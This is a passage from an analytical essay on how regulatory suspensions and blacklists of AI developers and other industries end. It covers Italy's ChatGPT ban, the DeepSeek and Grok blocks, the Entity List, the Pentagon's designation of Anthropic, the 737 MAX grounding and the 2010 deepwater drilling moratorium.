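OpenAI had done less than the conditions seemed to require on two points. It was still researching how to correct false output, and meanwhile it invited people to write in or use its form for objections and erasure. This arguably met the condition, because the panel had allowed erasure where correction was impossible. The age gate is harder to reconcile with the conditions. The panel had asked for a gate that kept out minors, and the press release announcing the conditions, the Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023),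 said that new users in Italy would have to declare that they were over 18. OpenAI's gate turned away only children under 13, and users aged 13 to 17 could get in by confirming that a parent had agreed.

The Garante welcomed OpenAI's "steps forward" anyway and let the service continue. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* says OpenAI responded to many of the objections, which is more accurate than saying it met every condition. It adds that OpenAI applied the changes across Europe, so Italy's ban also altered the service in other countries.

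### The duties that ran on

OpenAI narrowly met the deadlines for age checks. On 31 May it sent the Garante five possible methods, including Italy's public digital identity system and credit card checks. The Garante replied that the choice was up to the company. On 29 September, one day before the deadline, OpenAI reported that it had picked Yoti, an outside firm. Yoti would estimate a user's age from a selfie or read it from an identity document, and would pass on only the result. After a short trial, OpenAI added a credit card check and dropped one of the original options, Yoti's own app.

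OpenAI's information campaign did not satisfy the Garante. On the due date, 15 May, OpenAI reported an interview with its chief technology officer in the newspaper *La Repubblica*, paid notices in that paper and *La Stampa*, a web page, and a video that it hoped to make with the Garante. The ninth condition required OpenAI to agree the campaign with the Garante beforehand, but it had agreed none of these measures. The Garante objected strongly and asked for a new plan within days. OpenAI then proposed messages on national radio and television. In June the Garante answered that the plan fell below its expectations and would probably not reach the public it had hoped to inform. It also refused to let OpenAI use its logo.

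OpenAI later argued that it had had little more than a month, few staff and no experience of such campaigns, and that at worst it had misread the order. OpenAI was plainly at fault for failing to consult. But the panel had never said how long the campaign should run or how many people it should reach, so some of its expectations were undisclosed. When it ordered a second campaign in November 2024, it required OpenAI to submit a plan within 60 days, start within 45 days of the plan's approval, and run the campaign for six months. If it had set those terms in April 2023, both sides would have known by mid-May whether OpenAI was complying.

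### The fine and its annulment

In its November 2024 decision, the Garante also fined OpenAI €15 million. Of this, €5.68 million was for the failed campaign, €9 million was for the missing legal basis, poor information and lack of age checks before the ban, and only €320,000 was for failing to notify the Garante of the leak that started the affair. The Garante treated OpenAI's later repairs as a mitigating factor.

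The Garante thought the problem of false output was far from solved and classed it as a continuing breach. By then OpenAI had a recognised base in Ireland, and under the GDPR the authority in a company's European home country leads cross-border cases. The Garante therefore sent the Irish authority the file on inaccuracy, along with the question of whether legitimate interest, the basis OpenAI had chosen under the fifth condition, justified training on people's data.

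OpenAI challenged the decision in court. In March 2025 a judge suspended the fine on condition that the company guaranteed the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the city's court of first instance, annulled the whole decision. The Garante had argued that it could still punish breaches completed before 15 February 2024, when the Irish authority became the lead authority. The judge held that the date of the final decision determines which authority is competent, so the Garante should have handed over the entire case. She did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga made the same point when the full reasons appeared, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts only one European fine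 over generative AI, which was overturned.

The judgment did not overturn the 2023 ban or its conditions, because OpenAI had no European base when the Garante imposed them. But it removed the only penalty for breaking one of those conditions, along with the order to run the campaign properly. Nearly three years after ChatGPT returned, the ninth condition had cost OpenAI some newspaper advertising and substantial legal fees. A duty that continues after a suspension is effective only if the authority can still enforce it, and the Garante lost that power when OpenAI's legal base changed.

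Italy could still act in an emergency. The judge noted that any national authority may take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection, even if another country's authority leads the case. The GDPR limits such measures to three months, so a new Italian emergency order against OpenAI would have an expiry date, which the first order lacked.

### DeepSeek in South Korea, and Grok

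In February 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, took the milder step of urging the Chinese company DeepSeek to withdraw its chatbot app from the country's app stores, because its handling of personal data did not meet Korean law. DeepSeek did so, but people who already had the app could keep using it. The stated condition for the app's return, that the service comply with Korean privacy law, was broad.

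Downloads resumed in late April, after a little over two months. By then the commission had finished its own examination and found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. The suspension lasted more than twice as long as the Italian ban, but the commission had learned more by the end than the Italian regulator had. It could take longer partly because existing users had kept their access.

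The blocks on Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, were shorter and responded to a more obvious harm. In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok because people were using it to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. Malaysia and the Philippines restored access later that month and Indonesia at the start of February, so the longest block lasted about three weeks. Indonesia's communications ministry restored access on the basis of a letter from X, the social network that carries Grok, describing the steps X was taking. The ministry said the restoration was conditional and it could block Grok again.

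A company's letter is weaker evidence in the Grok case than it was in Italy. OpenAI wrote that it had published a notice, which anyone could check. X wrote about preventing a kind of picture, and its success could be tested only by repeatedly asking Grok for such pictures in new wordings, as the laboratory does in the Larkspur order.

### Why the suspensions were short

OpenAI could meet the demands easily. It had to write notices, build forms and add a question about age, while the Garante counted 1.8 million users in Italy in the month before the ban. When complying takes so little work, a company needs little faith in the regulator's promise to lift the ban. If the Garante had insisted that ChatGPT stop making false statements about people, the ban might never have ended, because OpenAI maintained that no one can make a language model fully accurate.

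Restoring access was also easy because OpenAI had blocked users by country and could unblock them the same day, without rebuilding a model. Anthropic was in the same position in June 2026. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI knew from 11 April which changes would be enough.

A list of conditions also works only if the company wants the market, and it is of little use against a company that denies it is subject to the regulator. In early 2025 the Garante restricted the use of Italian users' data by the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek, a chatbot that had gained millions of downloads within days (Garante, 2026). The companies had told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. In Korea, DeepSeek accepted that the law applied and negotiated its return.

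These reasons for speed also support the complaint that regulators let the chatbots back in exchange for unverified promises. The complaint is about half right for Italy. Anyone could check most of the seven early conditions on a public website, and OpenAI adopted a system of age checks by the September deadline. But the Garante accepted a looser age gate than it had asked for, and in April it had no evidence that the objection forms worked. The complaint applies less to South Korea, where the commission investigated before downloads resumed. It applies most to Indonesia, which restored access based on a description of future safeguards, even though the harm could recur as soon as access returned.

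In Italy, the power to reimpose a ban did not make up for this. When the campaign failed, the Garante could have tried to take ChatGPT offline again, but cutting off 1.8 million people over some missing radio messages would have been wildly disproportionate. Instead it wrote letters, waited eighteen months, and imposed a fine that did not last. It would have done better to require an agreed campaign plan, with the airtime already booked, as an eighth condition for ChatGPT's return. That might have kept ChatGPT offline for another two weeks, but OpenAI would have had a strong incentive to finish the plan quickly.

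## Blacklisting AI developers: the Entity List and the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Italian and Korean privacy regulators dealt with the chatbot's maker directly, whereas a blacklist works through a developer's suppliers and customers, who must stop dealing with the developer or ask permission first. Blacklists usually have no end date. The US Commerce Department's Entity List covers only foreign companies, including the Chinese AI developers SenseTime and Zhipu. The Pentagon used procurement law to blacklist Anthropic, an American company, in early 2026.

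### How a developer gets onto the Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first published the Entity List in 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction, and the grounds for listing have since broadened. BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* allows officials to list a foreign company if they have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy, or that there is a significant risk it will. Foreign policy includes the protection of human rights. A company can also be listed through no fault of its own, for instance because its government prevents American inspectors from checking where exported goods ended up.

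Commerce listed SenseTime, known for facial recognition, in October 2019 over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. It listed Zhipu, which makes large language models, in January 2025 for advancing China's military modernisation through AI research. Both companies rejected the accusations.

A listing starts with a proposal from one of the departments on the End-User Review Committee. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee's rules of procedure, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, give it 30 days to vote unless all the members agree to wait. If a majority votes in favour, BIS publishes an entry that names the company, the items that now need a licence, and the policy for judging applications. A distributor in Singapore must then apply to BIS before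 selling Zhipu an American product covered by the entry.

Officials start from a presumption that they will refuse licence applications involving most listed companies, but they used to approve many. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024) reports that officials approved 2,641 of the 3,934 applications involving listed Chinese companies between 2018 and 2023. Many of the approvals concerned the telecoms company Huawei and the chip maker SMIC, which were subject to looser licensing policies than most. By contrast, the Bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025 counts 16 new licences for all listed companies between April and December, and only for unusual situations such as winding down a business in a sanctioned country. Officials can therefore make a listing much harsher without voting on it again.

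### The way off the list

Since 2008 the regulations have expressly given a listed company the right to ask for removal. The company writes to the committee's chair with its reasons, and the members vote on the same 30-day timetable. BIS may remove a company that has stopped the activities in question and is unlikely to resume them, or that no longer poses a significant risk.

This is the closest thing the Entity List has to an exit condition. It is a poor one because it depends on a prediction about the company's future, and even a company that passes has no right to removal. BIS also lists addresses that look like fronts for diverting goods. The regulation gives examples of what might get an address removed, such as teaching the companies there about export rules or screening clients properly, but it gives none for a developer.

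A refused company may not learn what was missing either. The department only has to tell it the decision and that the decision is final, and the company cannot use the department's ordinary appeal procedure. The Wire China (2025) describes a Singaporean company that was "in limbo" when its lawyer, Doug Jacobson, pleaded its case to senior Commerce officials early in the first Trump presidency. Few companies seem to request removal. PolicyRisk's *Commerce Seeks Input on Entity List Removal Requests* summarises a notice in which the department expected about 20 requests, including those for a second, milder list. The Entity List alone covers more than 3,400 entities, according to the data firm Kharon. Some of those entities are smuggling fronts with no case to make, so the low number of requests doesn't prove that honest companies have given up.

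The voting rule is the larger obstacle, because the committee can add a company by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove it or change its entry.

A hypothetical foreign AI developer, Heron, is proposed for listing because it supplies an army. Commerce, Defense and Energy vote in favor, State votes against, and Heron is listed by three votes to one. Two years later, Heron has ended its military contracts. Commerce, State and Energy vote to remove it, but Defense votes against, and Heron stays on the list because removal must be unanimous. If Heron were not already listed and Defense proposed adding it now, the proposal would fail by three votes to one. With the same evidence and the same departmental views, the outcome depends on whether Heron was already on the list.

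Suppose each of the four departments has an 80% chance of supporting any proposal, independently of the others. A listing then gets the three votes it needs about 82% of the time, and a removal gets all four votes about 41% of the time. If the Treasury joins as a fifth voter, the chance of a listing rises to 94% and the chance of a removal falls to 33%. In practice, the departments consult each other and see much of the same intelligence, so the gap between listings and removals is probably smaller.

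A single department's veto can be overturned. A department that loses a vote can appeal to a more senior committee, then to a review board, and finally to the President, and neither the committee nor the board has to be unanimous. Only a department can appeal, so Heron would need one that was willing to oppose Defense on its behalf.

There is a case for making it harder to remove a company from the Entity List than to add one. If the committee removes a company by mistake, the company can stockpile American chips before it is relisted, and relisting it won't recover them. One department may also know something the others don't. These are good reasons to require strong evidence for a removal, but they don't explain why the company can't find out what evidence would be enough. The regular reviews of the list, which the Bureau of Industry and Security describes as annual, don't solve this problem.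 The committee checks whether the reasons for each listing still apply, but nobody has to vote to renew a listing, so a company stays on the list unless every department agrees to remove it.

### Who has left the list, and why

BIS does not seem to publish a running total of removals from the Entity List. Eleven rules and announcements between 2009 and August 2026 record 25 removals, and there have surely been others. SenseTime and Zhipu are not among the 25.

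The Bureau of Industry and Security removed thirteen entities from the Entity List in 2017 and 2018 after they requested it, through *Removal of Certain Persons From the Entity List* and two similar rules. Their requests explain how the cases began, but little about what persuaded the committee. Two more entities came off after the annual review, according to the bureau's *Removal and Modification of Certain Entries From the Entity List* (2009). The newest removal, of a Turkish company in August 2026, resulted from a unanimous vote, according to *US Commerce Department Removes Turkish Entity from Export Control Entity List*.

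The more recent announcements give fuller reasons:

- In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed Hefei Bitland, a Chinese company, because it had dissolved.
- On the same occasion it removed Sandvine, a maker of network-monitoring equipment, which had made reforms to stop misuse of its technology against democracy and human rights, in the summary by MLex (2024).
- In January 2025 it removed three Indian entities so that the two countries could cooperate more closely on critical minerals and clean energy.
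- In November 2025 it removed a Chinese entity that had promised better export compliance, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Lifted for Chinese Entities*.

Only Sandvine and the Chinese entity changed their behaviour or promised to. The Chinese entity's removal also took effect on 10 November 2025, the day a concession made to China in trade talks began, so diplomacy may have helped. The Indian case was openly diplomatic. Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, spoke of "incentives for working with the U.S." India could respond to these as a country, but a listed developer in China has no control over its government's foreign policy.

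The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has written a better exit condition for its Unverified List, which names foreign parties whose honesty it has been unable to confirm. The Commerce Department alone decides on removal, and it removes a party once officials complete a satisfactory check on how that party uses American goods. After China cooperated with such checks, a single BIS announcement took a net 25 Chinese parties off its restricted lists, as many as all eleven of the Entity List announcements combined.

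### The affiliates rule and its suspension

Until 2025, a listed developer could usually keep buying through a subsidiary that was legally separate and not itself listed. BIS closed this route on 30 September 2025 by extending the restrictions to foreign companies in which listed parties own at least half. The rule adds their stakes together, so it covers a company owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another (National Law Review, *BIS's 50% Rule*). Koren and Spicher (2026) estimate in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* that this extended the restrictions to about 20,000 more companies in China alone.

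Under what exporters call the affiliates rule, a subsidiary has a much clearer way out than its parent. If the listed owners in that example sell 1% of the subsidiary's shares to an unconnected buyer, their stake falls to 49% and the rule stops applying to the subsidiary, without a petition or a vote. The rule's weakness is that it is based on ownership rather than control, so the owners could sell the shares and still appoint the board.

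The rule was in force for about six weeks. On 30 October 2025 Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and the United States agreed to suspend it for a year in exchange for China suspending its limits on rare earth exports. The suspension began on 10 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) specified that the rule would return on 10 November 2026 and stay in force indefinitely, so companies knew a year ahead what would happen if nobody acted.

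At the end of October 2026, it was still unclear whether BIS would extend its suspension of the Affiliates Rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced in September that the trade truce would run for two more months, but BIS had published nothing about the rule. On 9 November, the last day of the suspension, BIS published an extension through 10 January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that the rule will return after that unless BIS acts again. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), BIS gave no substantive reason for the extension and put off considering the public's comments on the rule.

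BIS set a date and a default outcome, and met its own deadline, but nobody appears to have used the year to examine whether the rule was sound. The suspension depends on the truce, so a subsidiary of a listed developer can do nothing to prolong it, even by improving its own compliance. The subsidiary can better judge how long the suspension will last by following news about rare earths.

The truce also interrupted additions to the list. Koren and Spicher found that BIS had added to it every 35 days on average between 2018 and 2024, then made no additions from October 2025 to late June 2026. They argue that this erodes the list's value, because procurement networks keep moving to new intermediaries. One company on the list, Tenco Technology, changed its name twice in three years. BIS could easily end such a pause formally, but it would have to find the new intermediaries before it could list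 them.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two later disagreed over how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's family of models. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

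The talks failed, and in February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. In March the government declared the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, which allowed the Pentagon to remove Claude from its own systems and to stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. Hegseth had allowed up to six months to phase Claude out, so military users did not lose access overnight, as Fable 5's customers did that June. The phase-out limited how fast the measure took effect but did not determine when it would end. The Pentagon was apparently still removing Claude in late September, after the six months had passed.

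The Pentagon was concerned about reliability. Anthropic trains Claude, builds restrictions into it and could change it in an update, so an officer might find in the middle of an operation that the model refuses a task. Anthropic replied that the government was punishing it for opposing these uses, had misused a national security law, and had bypassed the normal way to cancel a contract. The last complaint matters for judging the Pentagon's motives, because a customer that distrusts a supplier can protect itself by not buying, but the designation also affected the supplier's other customers. The Pentagon could answer that a contractor's software ends up in its systems too.

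Anthropic challenged the two designations in two courts and got opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defence procurement statute, as unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her as finding a wish "to make a public example out of Anthropic" and no articulable basis for thinking that the company would sabotage its model.

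On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which covers the risk that somebody may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, did not think the statute treats a contractor's honest and open enforcement of its restrictions as that kind of risk.

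Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticizes the majority. The law firm points out that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the government version of Claude, once it was in use. The court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The firm asks whether, on that reasoning, a cloud company would become a supply-chain risk by threatening to cut off a department that doesn't pay its bills. The question is fair because almost every software supplier can alter its product.

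By mid-November Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The FASCSA designation stays in force until a court or the government changes it. Under it, contractors may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in government work, report that use, and stop it if the Pentagon tells them to. Agencies outside the Pentagon may still buy from the company. Judge Lin's injunction against the other designation also stands, but it gives contractors little relief while the FASCSA designation remains.

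### What would end the designation

The government has apparently set no end date or written condition for lifting the designation. The implied condition is that Anthropic accept the "all lawful purposes" terms. The appeals court majority's finding that Hegseth acted because of the failed negotiations, not the company's public criticism, supports this reading.

Even so, Anthropic could not be sure that signing a contract would end the designation. The company would still train Claude and be able to update it, and the court accepted that ability as a ground for the designation. The majority also held Anthropic's doubts about the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy against it, and a contract would not remove those doubts. If Judge Lin is right that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, new terms would not address their real complaint. A published condition could remove this uncertainty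 by stating that the designation ends on the day the company signs.

Better assurance might still not have produced a deal. If a company is certain of release, *r* = 1 in the first section's inequality, and it complies only if *C* < *dS*, meaning that it expects to lose less by complying than by refusing. To comply with the June order, Anthropic had to provide a classifier and some promises. To end the Pentagon's designation, it would have to give up the two limits that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly refused to drop, and eight months later it was still in court. Even when an exit condition is clear, a company may find it unacceptable.

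In an earlier article, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reported that the government had proposed contract terms that would let it use every AI tool it buys without restriction. If the government adopts them, any developer that insists on limits will lose government business without a designation, and the Pentagon will have less need to make an example of one company.

### Changing conduct and denying capability

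The Pentagon's designation at least implies something Anthropic could do to end it, while some listings do not. A listing meant to change conduct is coercion in Schelling's sense, and it has achieved its purpose once the developer stops a particular activity. Other listings are meant to deny capability, which is closer to what Schelling calls brute force. The government wants the developer, or its country, to have less computing power or weaker models, regardless of how the developer behaves.

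SenseTime could in principle get off the Entity List as Sandvine did, by ending its surveillance work and letting outsiders confirm it. Zhipu was listed for helping to modernise the Chinese military through advanced AI research. It could refuse military contracts, but the Bureau of Industry and Security argues that China blurs the line between its military and commercial institutions, so officials might still expect the military to benefit from Zhipu's research. Zhipu could remove that concern completely only if it stopped developing AI.

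The Bureau of Industry and Security has stated the second aim openly in other listings. When it added 80 entities from several countries in March 2025, it titled the announcement *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025).

The unanimity rule makes it hard to separate the aim of changing a company's conduct from that of denying it capability. If SenseTime reforms and State is satisfied, Defense may still want to keep American technology from a large Chinese AI company, and its vote alone keeps the company on the list unless another department escalates the case. A listing meant to improve conduct can therefore continue as a denial of capability without anyone deciding to change its purpose. A mandate limit in the entry would prevent this by allowing the committee to consider only the conduct for which it listed the company. A department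 with a different concern would then have to propose a new listing and win a majority for it.

If the aim really is to deny capability, the government has no use for an assurance, but exporters are losing sales and still need to know when the restriction will end. The exit condition then has to depend on something other than the developer's behaviour, and the best candidate is whether the technology is generally available. Since 1969, Congress has required officials to consider whether foreign suppliers offer a product before restricting its export. BIS itself says that when foreign suppliers do, a unilateral restriction may have little strategic value and may harm American industry. It approved touchpads and touchscreen sensors for Huawei, for example, because Chinese companies could easily get them elsewhere.

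Such a condition might end the licence requirement for a type of chip once two manufacturers outside American control have sold a comparable chip in quantity for six months. An official could check that from product tests and sales records, without guessing at anyone's intentions. But people would argue over what counts as "comparable", and exporters would have an incentive to exaggerate what their foreign rivals can make.

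This condition is awkward because it is met when the policy has stopped working. It also gives China another reason to build its own chips, though China already has reason enough. But a restriction that no longer keeps anything from anyone only costs American companies sales, and without the condition it could continue for years because no department wants to be the one that lifts it. The condition also suits a rule about a product better than a list of names, since the committee would have to remove hundreds of listed companies one by one, each by unanimous vote. In 2024, BIS similarly called country-wide controls based on technological capability more durable and effective than relying on particular companies alone.

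## Grounded aircraft and halted drilling: proof of repair against a fixed date

Two American safety halts outside AI have already ended. In March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX without setting an end date. It lifted the ban twenty months later, and airlines could fly each aircraft once they had repaired it. In May 2010, after an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig, the Interior Department stopped deepwater drilling for six months. It applied the same six-month period to every rig, whatever its condition.

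### The grounding order

A 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing found that one faulty sensor could make the flight control system push the nose down. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying but told airlines to add a procedure for this to the flight manual. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

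Regulators in dozens of countries then grounded the MAX while the FAA still defended it, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019). The FAA reversed itself on 13 March, after wreckage and satellite tracking showed similarities between the crashes. It had acted sooner in 2013, when it grounded the Boeing 787 over a series of battery fires that killed nobody, so the number of deaths doesn't explain when the FAA acts. It probably waited in 2018 because it thought pilots could manage the fault with a checklist.

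Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting administrator, signed the order, which appears in *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019). It would stay in force until the administrator found the ban "no longer necessary to address an emergency". This exit condition is about as vague as what US officials told Anthropic in June 2026. But Boeing was better placed than Anthropic, because federal regulations already set out what a safe airliner must do, such as fly on and land safely after any single failure. Boeing could design a repair to that standard long before the FAA published a list of what it wanted.

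Elwell also allowed for the repair work. Airlines could get permits to fly empty aircraft to storage or maintenance, and Boeing could fly test aircraft to support changes to the design. Lutnick, by contrast, kept Anthropic's foreign staff away from the company's own models for the first two weeks.

### Repair, validation and return

The faulty function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moves the tail to push the nose down when the aircraft is flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. It is meant to make the control column harder to pull in that situation, as the regulations require. In the original version, a falsely high angle reading from a single sensor could trigger MCAS repeatedly.

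The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) sets out the repair. The new software activates MCAS only with input from both of the aircraft's angle sensors, and shuts it off for the rest of the flight if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. It allows one activation for each steep-angle event, and limits the movement so that a pilot can still control the aircraft with the column alone. Airlines also had to install a warning for disagreeing sensors, separate some wiring and adopt new crew procedures.

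An independent board reviewed the redesign. Its members came from the Air Force, NASA and a federal transport research centre, along with FAA specialists who had not worked on the original certification. The FAA reports that it and Boeing resolved every finding the board thought had to be settled before the aircraft returned to service. In September 2020, regulators from the United States, Brazil, Canada and the European Union tried out the procedures with airline pilots of varying experience. They concluded that MAX pilots needed special training, including time in a full flight simulator.

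The FAA had published its proposed repairs on 6 August and received about 230 submissions. Families of people killed in Ethiopia questioned the basic design, and several commenters wanted MCAS removed. The FAA answered that the aircraft could fly and land safely with MCAS working or switched off, and that analysis, simulation and flight tests had confirmed this. It kept the system and made only minor changes to two checklists. The FAA rejected the families' argument, but it had to answer them in public against a written standard. Lutnick never had to give the public or Anthropic's customers such an answer.

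The FAA approved the new design on 17 November 2020 and rescinded the grounding order the next day in *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020). For the existing American fleet, the rescission took effect when the FAA published its repair directive on 20 November. The directive prohibited each aircraft from flying until its operator had made the repairs. The operator also had to test the sensors, make a readiness flight, and complete the required maintenance and pilot training. Airlines could return aircraft to service sooner by working faster, but not by waiting without making the repairs.

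### Six months for every rig

The Deepwater Horizon exploded on 20 April 2010 while its crew was closing off BP's Macondo well in almost 5,000 feet of water. Eleven workers died, and oil poured into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months. On 28 May, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months. His officials defined deepwater as anything over 500 feet, stopped work on 33 wells and refused to consider new permits. Wells already in production could continue operating.

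Hornbeck Offshore Services, which runs supply vessels for the rigs, sued with other companies, and on 22 June Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium. His ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (2010), accepted that a suspension based on a rational reading of the evidence could be lawful. He found that Salazar had probably acted arbitrarily, because nothing connected the findings in his department's safety report with a halt this broad:

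- The report discussed the special difficulty of drilling below 1,000 feet and never mentioned 500.
- It did not explain how long the recommended safety measures would take, so nothing supported a period of six months.
- It did not analyse the danger from the other 33 wells, although most of the rigs had passed an inspection since the explosion.
- Salazar had apparently not considered suspending each rig until it met the new safety rules.

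The report also implied that outside engineers had endorsed the moratorium. Several of them objected publicly, saying that they had envisaged a narrower moratorium and that officials had added the blanket one after the engineers' review.

Feldman asked, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" David Guest, a lawyer for the environmental group Earthjustice, used the same comparison to argue the opposite. If a 747 crashed, he said in the group's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, the government could reasonably ground the fleet until it knew the cause.

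The MAX grounding partly supports each of them. The FAA grounded every MAX before it knew the cause, but those aircraft were nearly identical, while the rigs belonged to many operators. The rigs could still have shared a defect, because only a few manufacturers made blowout preventers, the devices meant to seal an out-of-control well. Feldman's alternative of releasing each rig once it complied is close to how the FAA ended its grounding. But it would have been hard to use in June 2010, because the preventer that had apparently failed was still on the seabed and nobody could say what operators had to fix.

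### The replacement order and the early end

Salazar withdrew the first order on 12 July and issued another. The Department of the Interior's *Decision memorandum regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* (2010) defined the halt by the type of blowout preventer instead of water depth. Feldman's court observed in a later *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* ruling (2010) that the second order in practice covered "precisely the same rigs". It also had the same end date as the first, 30 November.

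Salazar gave much fuller reasons. He wanted time to learn what had caused the blowout, time for the industry to find ways to contain another one, and proof that operators could respond to a second spill while BP was using so much of the available equipment. He tied the end date to a work schedule. His drilling regulator had to report by 31 October, new safety rules were due in the autumn, and the hurricane season would end on 30 November. Legal Planet's *Interior hits the pause button again* (2010) judged that this answered the court's main concern. But Salazar had fixed the date in May, so he may have come up with some of these reasons later to justify it.

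The second order also had something like an exit condition, because Salazar could change it early if he decided the threats had been "sufficiently addressed". The regulator reported on 1 October, a month ahead of its deadline, and Salazar lifted the moratorium on 12 October, seven weeks before it would have expired. In the Department of the Interior's *Termination of the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities*, he cited new rules on well design and blowout preventers, the sealing of BP's well in September, and a promise by the major oil companies to spend $1 billion on a containment system.

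Drilling did not automatically restart that day. Before the regulator could approve a well, the operator's chief executive had to certify that the company complied with all the rules, and the operator had to prove that there were enforceable commitments to provide containment equipment after a blowout. The regulator also intended to inspect each operation before drilling resumed. Salazar had replaced a fixed date for everyone with proof from each operator, much as Feldman had suggested. But his department was still working out how to make the containment commitments enforceable, so an operator with a sound rig could not tell from the memorandum when it would get a permit.

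### What the court's victory was worth

In February 2011 the district court held the Interior Department in contempt. The court saw defiance in the department's immediate announcement to Congress and the industry that a new halt was coming, and in its failure to first ask the court to send the matter back to the department. It did not treat the second moratorium itself as a violation. The court later awarded the companies about $530,000 in legal fees and costs. An appeals court reversed both decisions by two votes to one. Southwick (2013), in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*, wrote for the majority that Feldman had blocked the first order because Salazar had failed to explain it. The injunction did not forbid a new moratorium, "or even an identical" one, or require the department to return to court before issuing one. Southwick added that the case would have been very different if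 Feldman had held that Salazar lacked the power to stop drilling. Judge Jennifer Elrod, dissenting, feared that this reading would encourage litigants to find creative ways around court orders.

The companies had gained little in the meantime either. Six days after Feldman's ruling, an Interior official told industry representatives at a meeting that the department intended to issue a second moratorium. One executive there took this as a signal not to spend money on restarting. In July the appeals court refused to suspend the injunction, partly because there was no sign that anyone was about to drill. This is the assurance problem again, since a company will not pay to restart if it expects another order within weeks.

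### Counting the cost

Feldman was told that about 150,000 jobs were directly related to offshore operations and that the companies suing employed more than 11,875 people. These figures show how much was at risk, but they don't measure the damage the moratorium caused, because many of those jobs depended on existing wells, which Salazar never shut. The government argued that the plaintiffs' losses involved only a small percentage of the affected rigs. Feldman thought this trivialised the losses, because lost contracts and the departure of rigs for other countries would affect the whole region.

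The legal test gave neither side much reason to produce a careful estimate. A court will not normally issue an emergency injunction over a loss that money can later compensate, but it may if the loss is especially hard to calculate. The companies therefore benefited from calling the damage large and hard to measure, while the government benefited from calling it small. Any good estimate would also have to separate the effects of the moratorium from those of the spill, which had closed nearly a third of the Gulf to fishing.

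Salazar acknowledged in July that the halt would seriously hurt rig workers and those who supported them. He also maintained that the law did not require him to weigh that harm against the threat, according to Resilience's *This is now* (2010).

### What each design got right

If Elwell had copied the drilling moratorium's six-month limit, the MAX would have been free to fly again in mid-September 2019 with a known and fatal defect, unless the FAA had renewed the ban. The FAA did not publish its proposed repairs until almost eleven months after that date. Making the return depend on the repair kept the aircraft grounded for as long as the danger lasted, and it gave Boeing and the airlines a reason to finish the work.

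However, nobody could say how long the grounding would last. Elwell set no review dates, and the law required the FAA to start work on the emergency immediately but set no deadline for finishing. Airlines had to plan without knowing whether the fleet would return in three months or three years. If Boeing had been unable to find a repair, the order could have grounded the MAX permanently without anyone deciding that it should.

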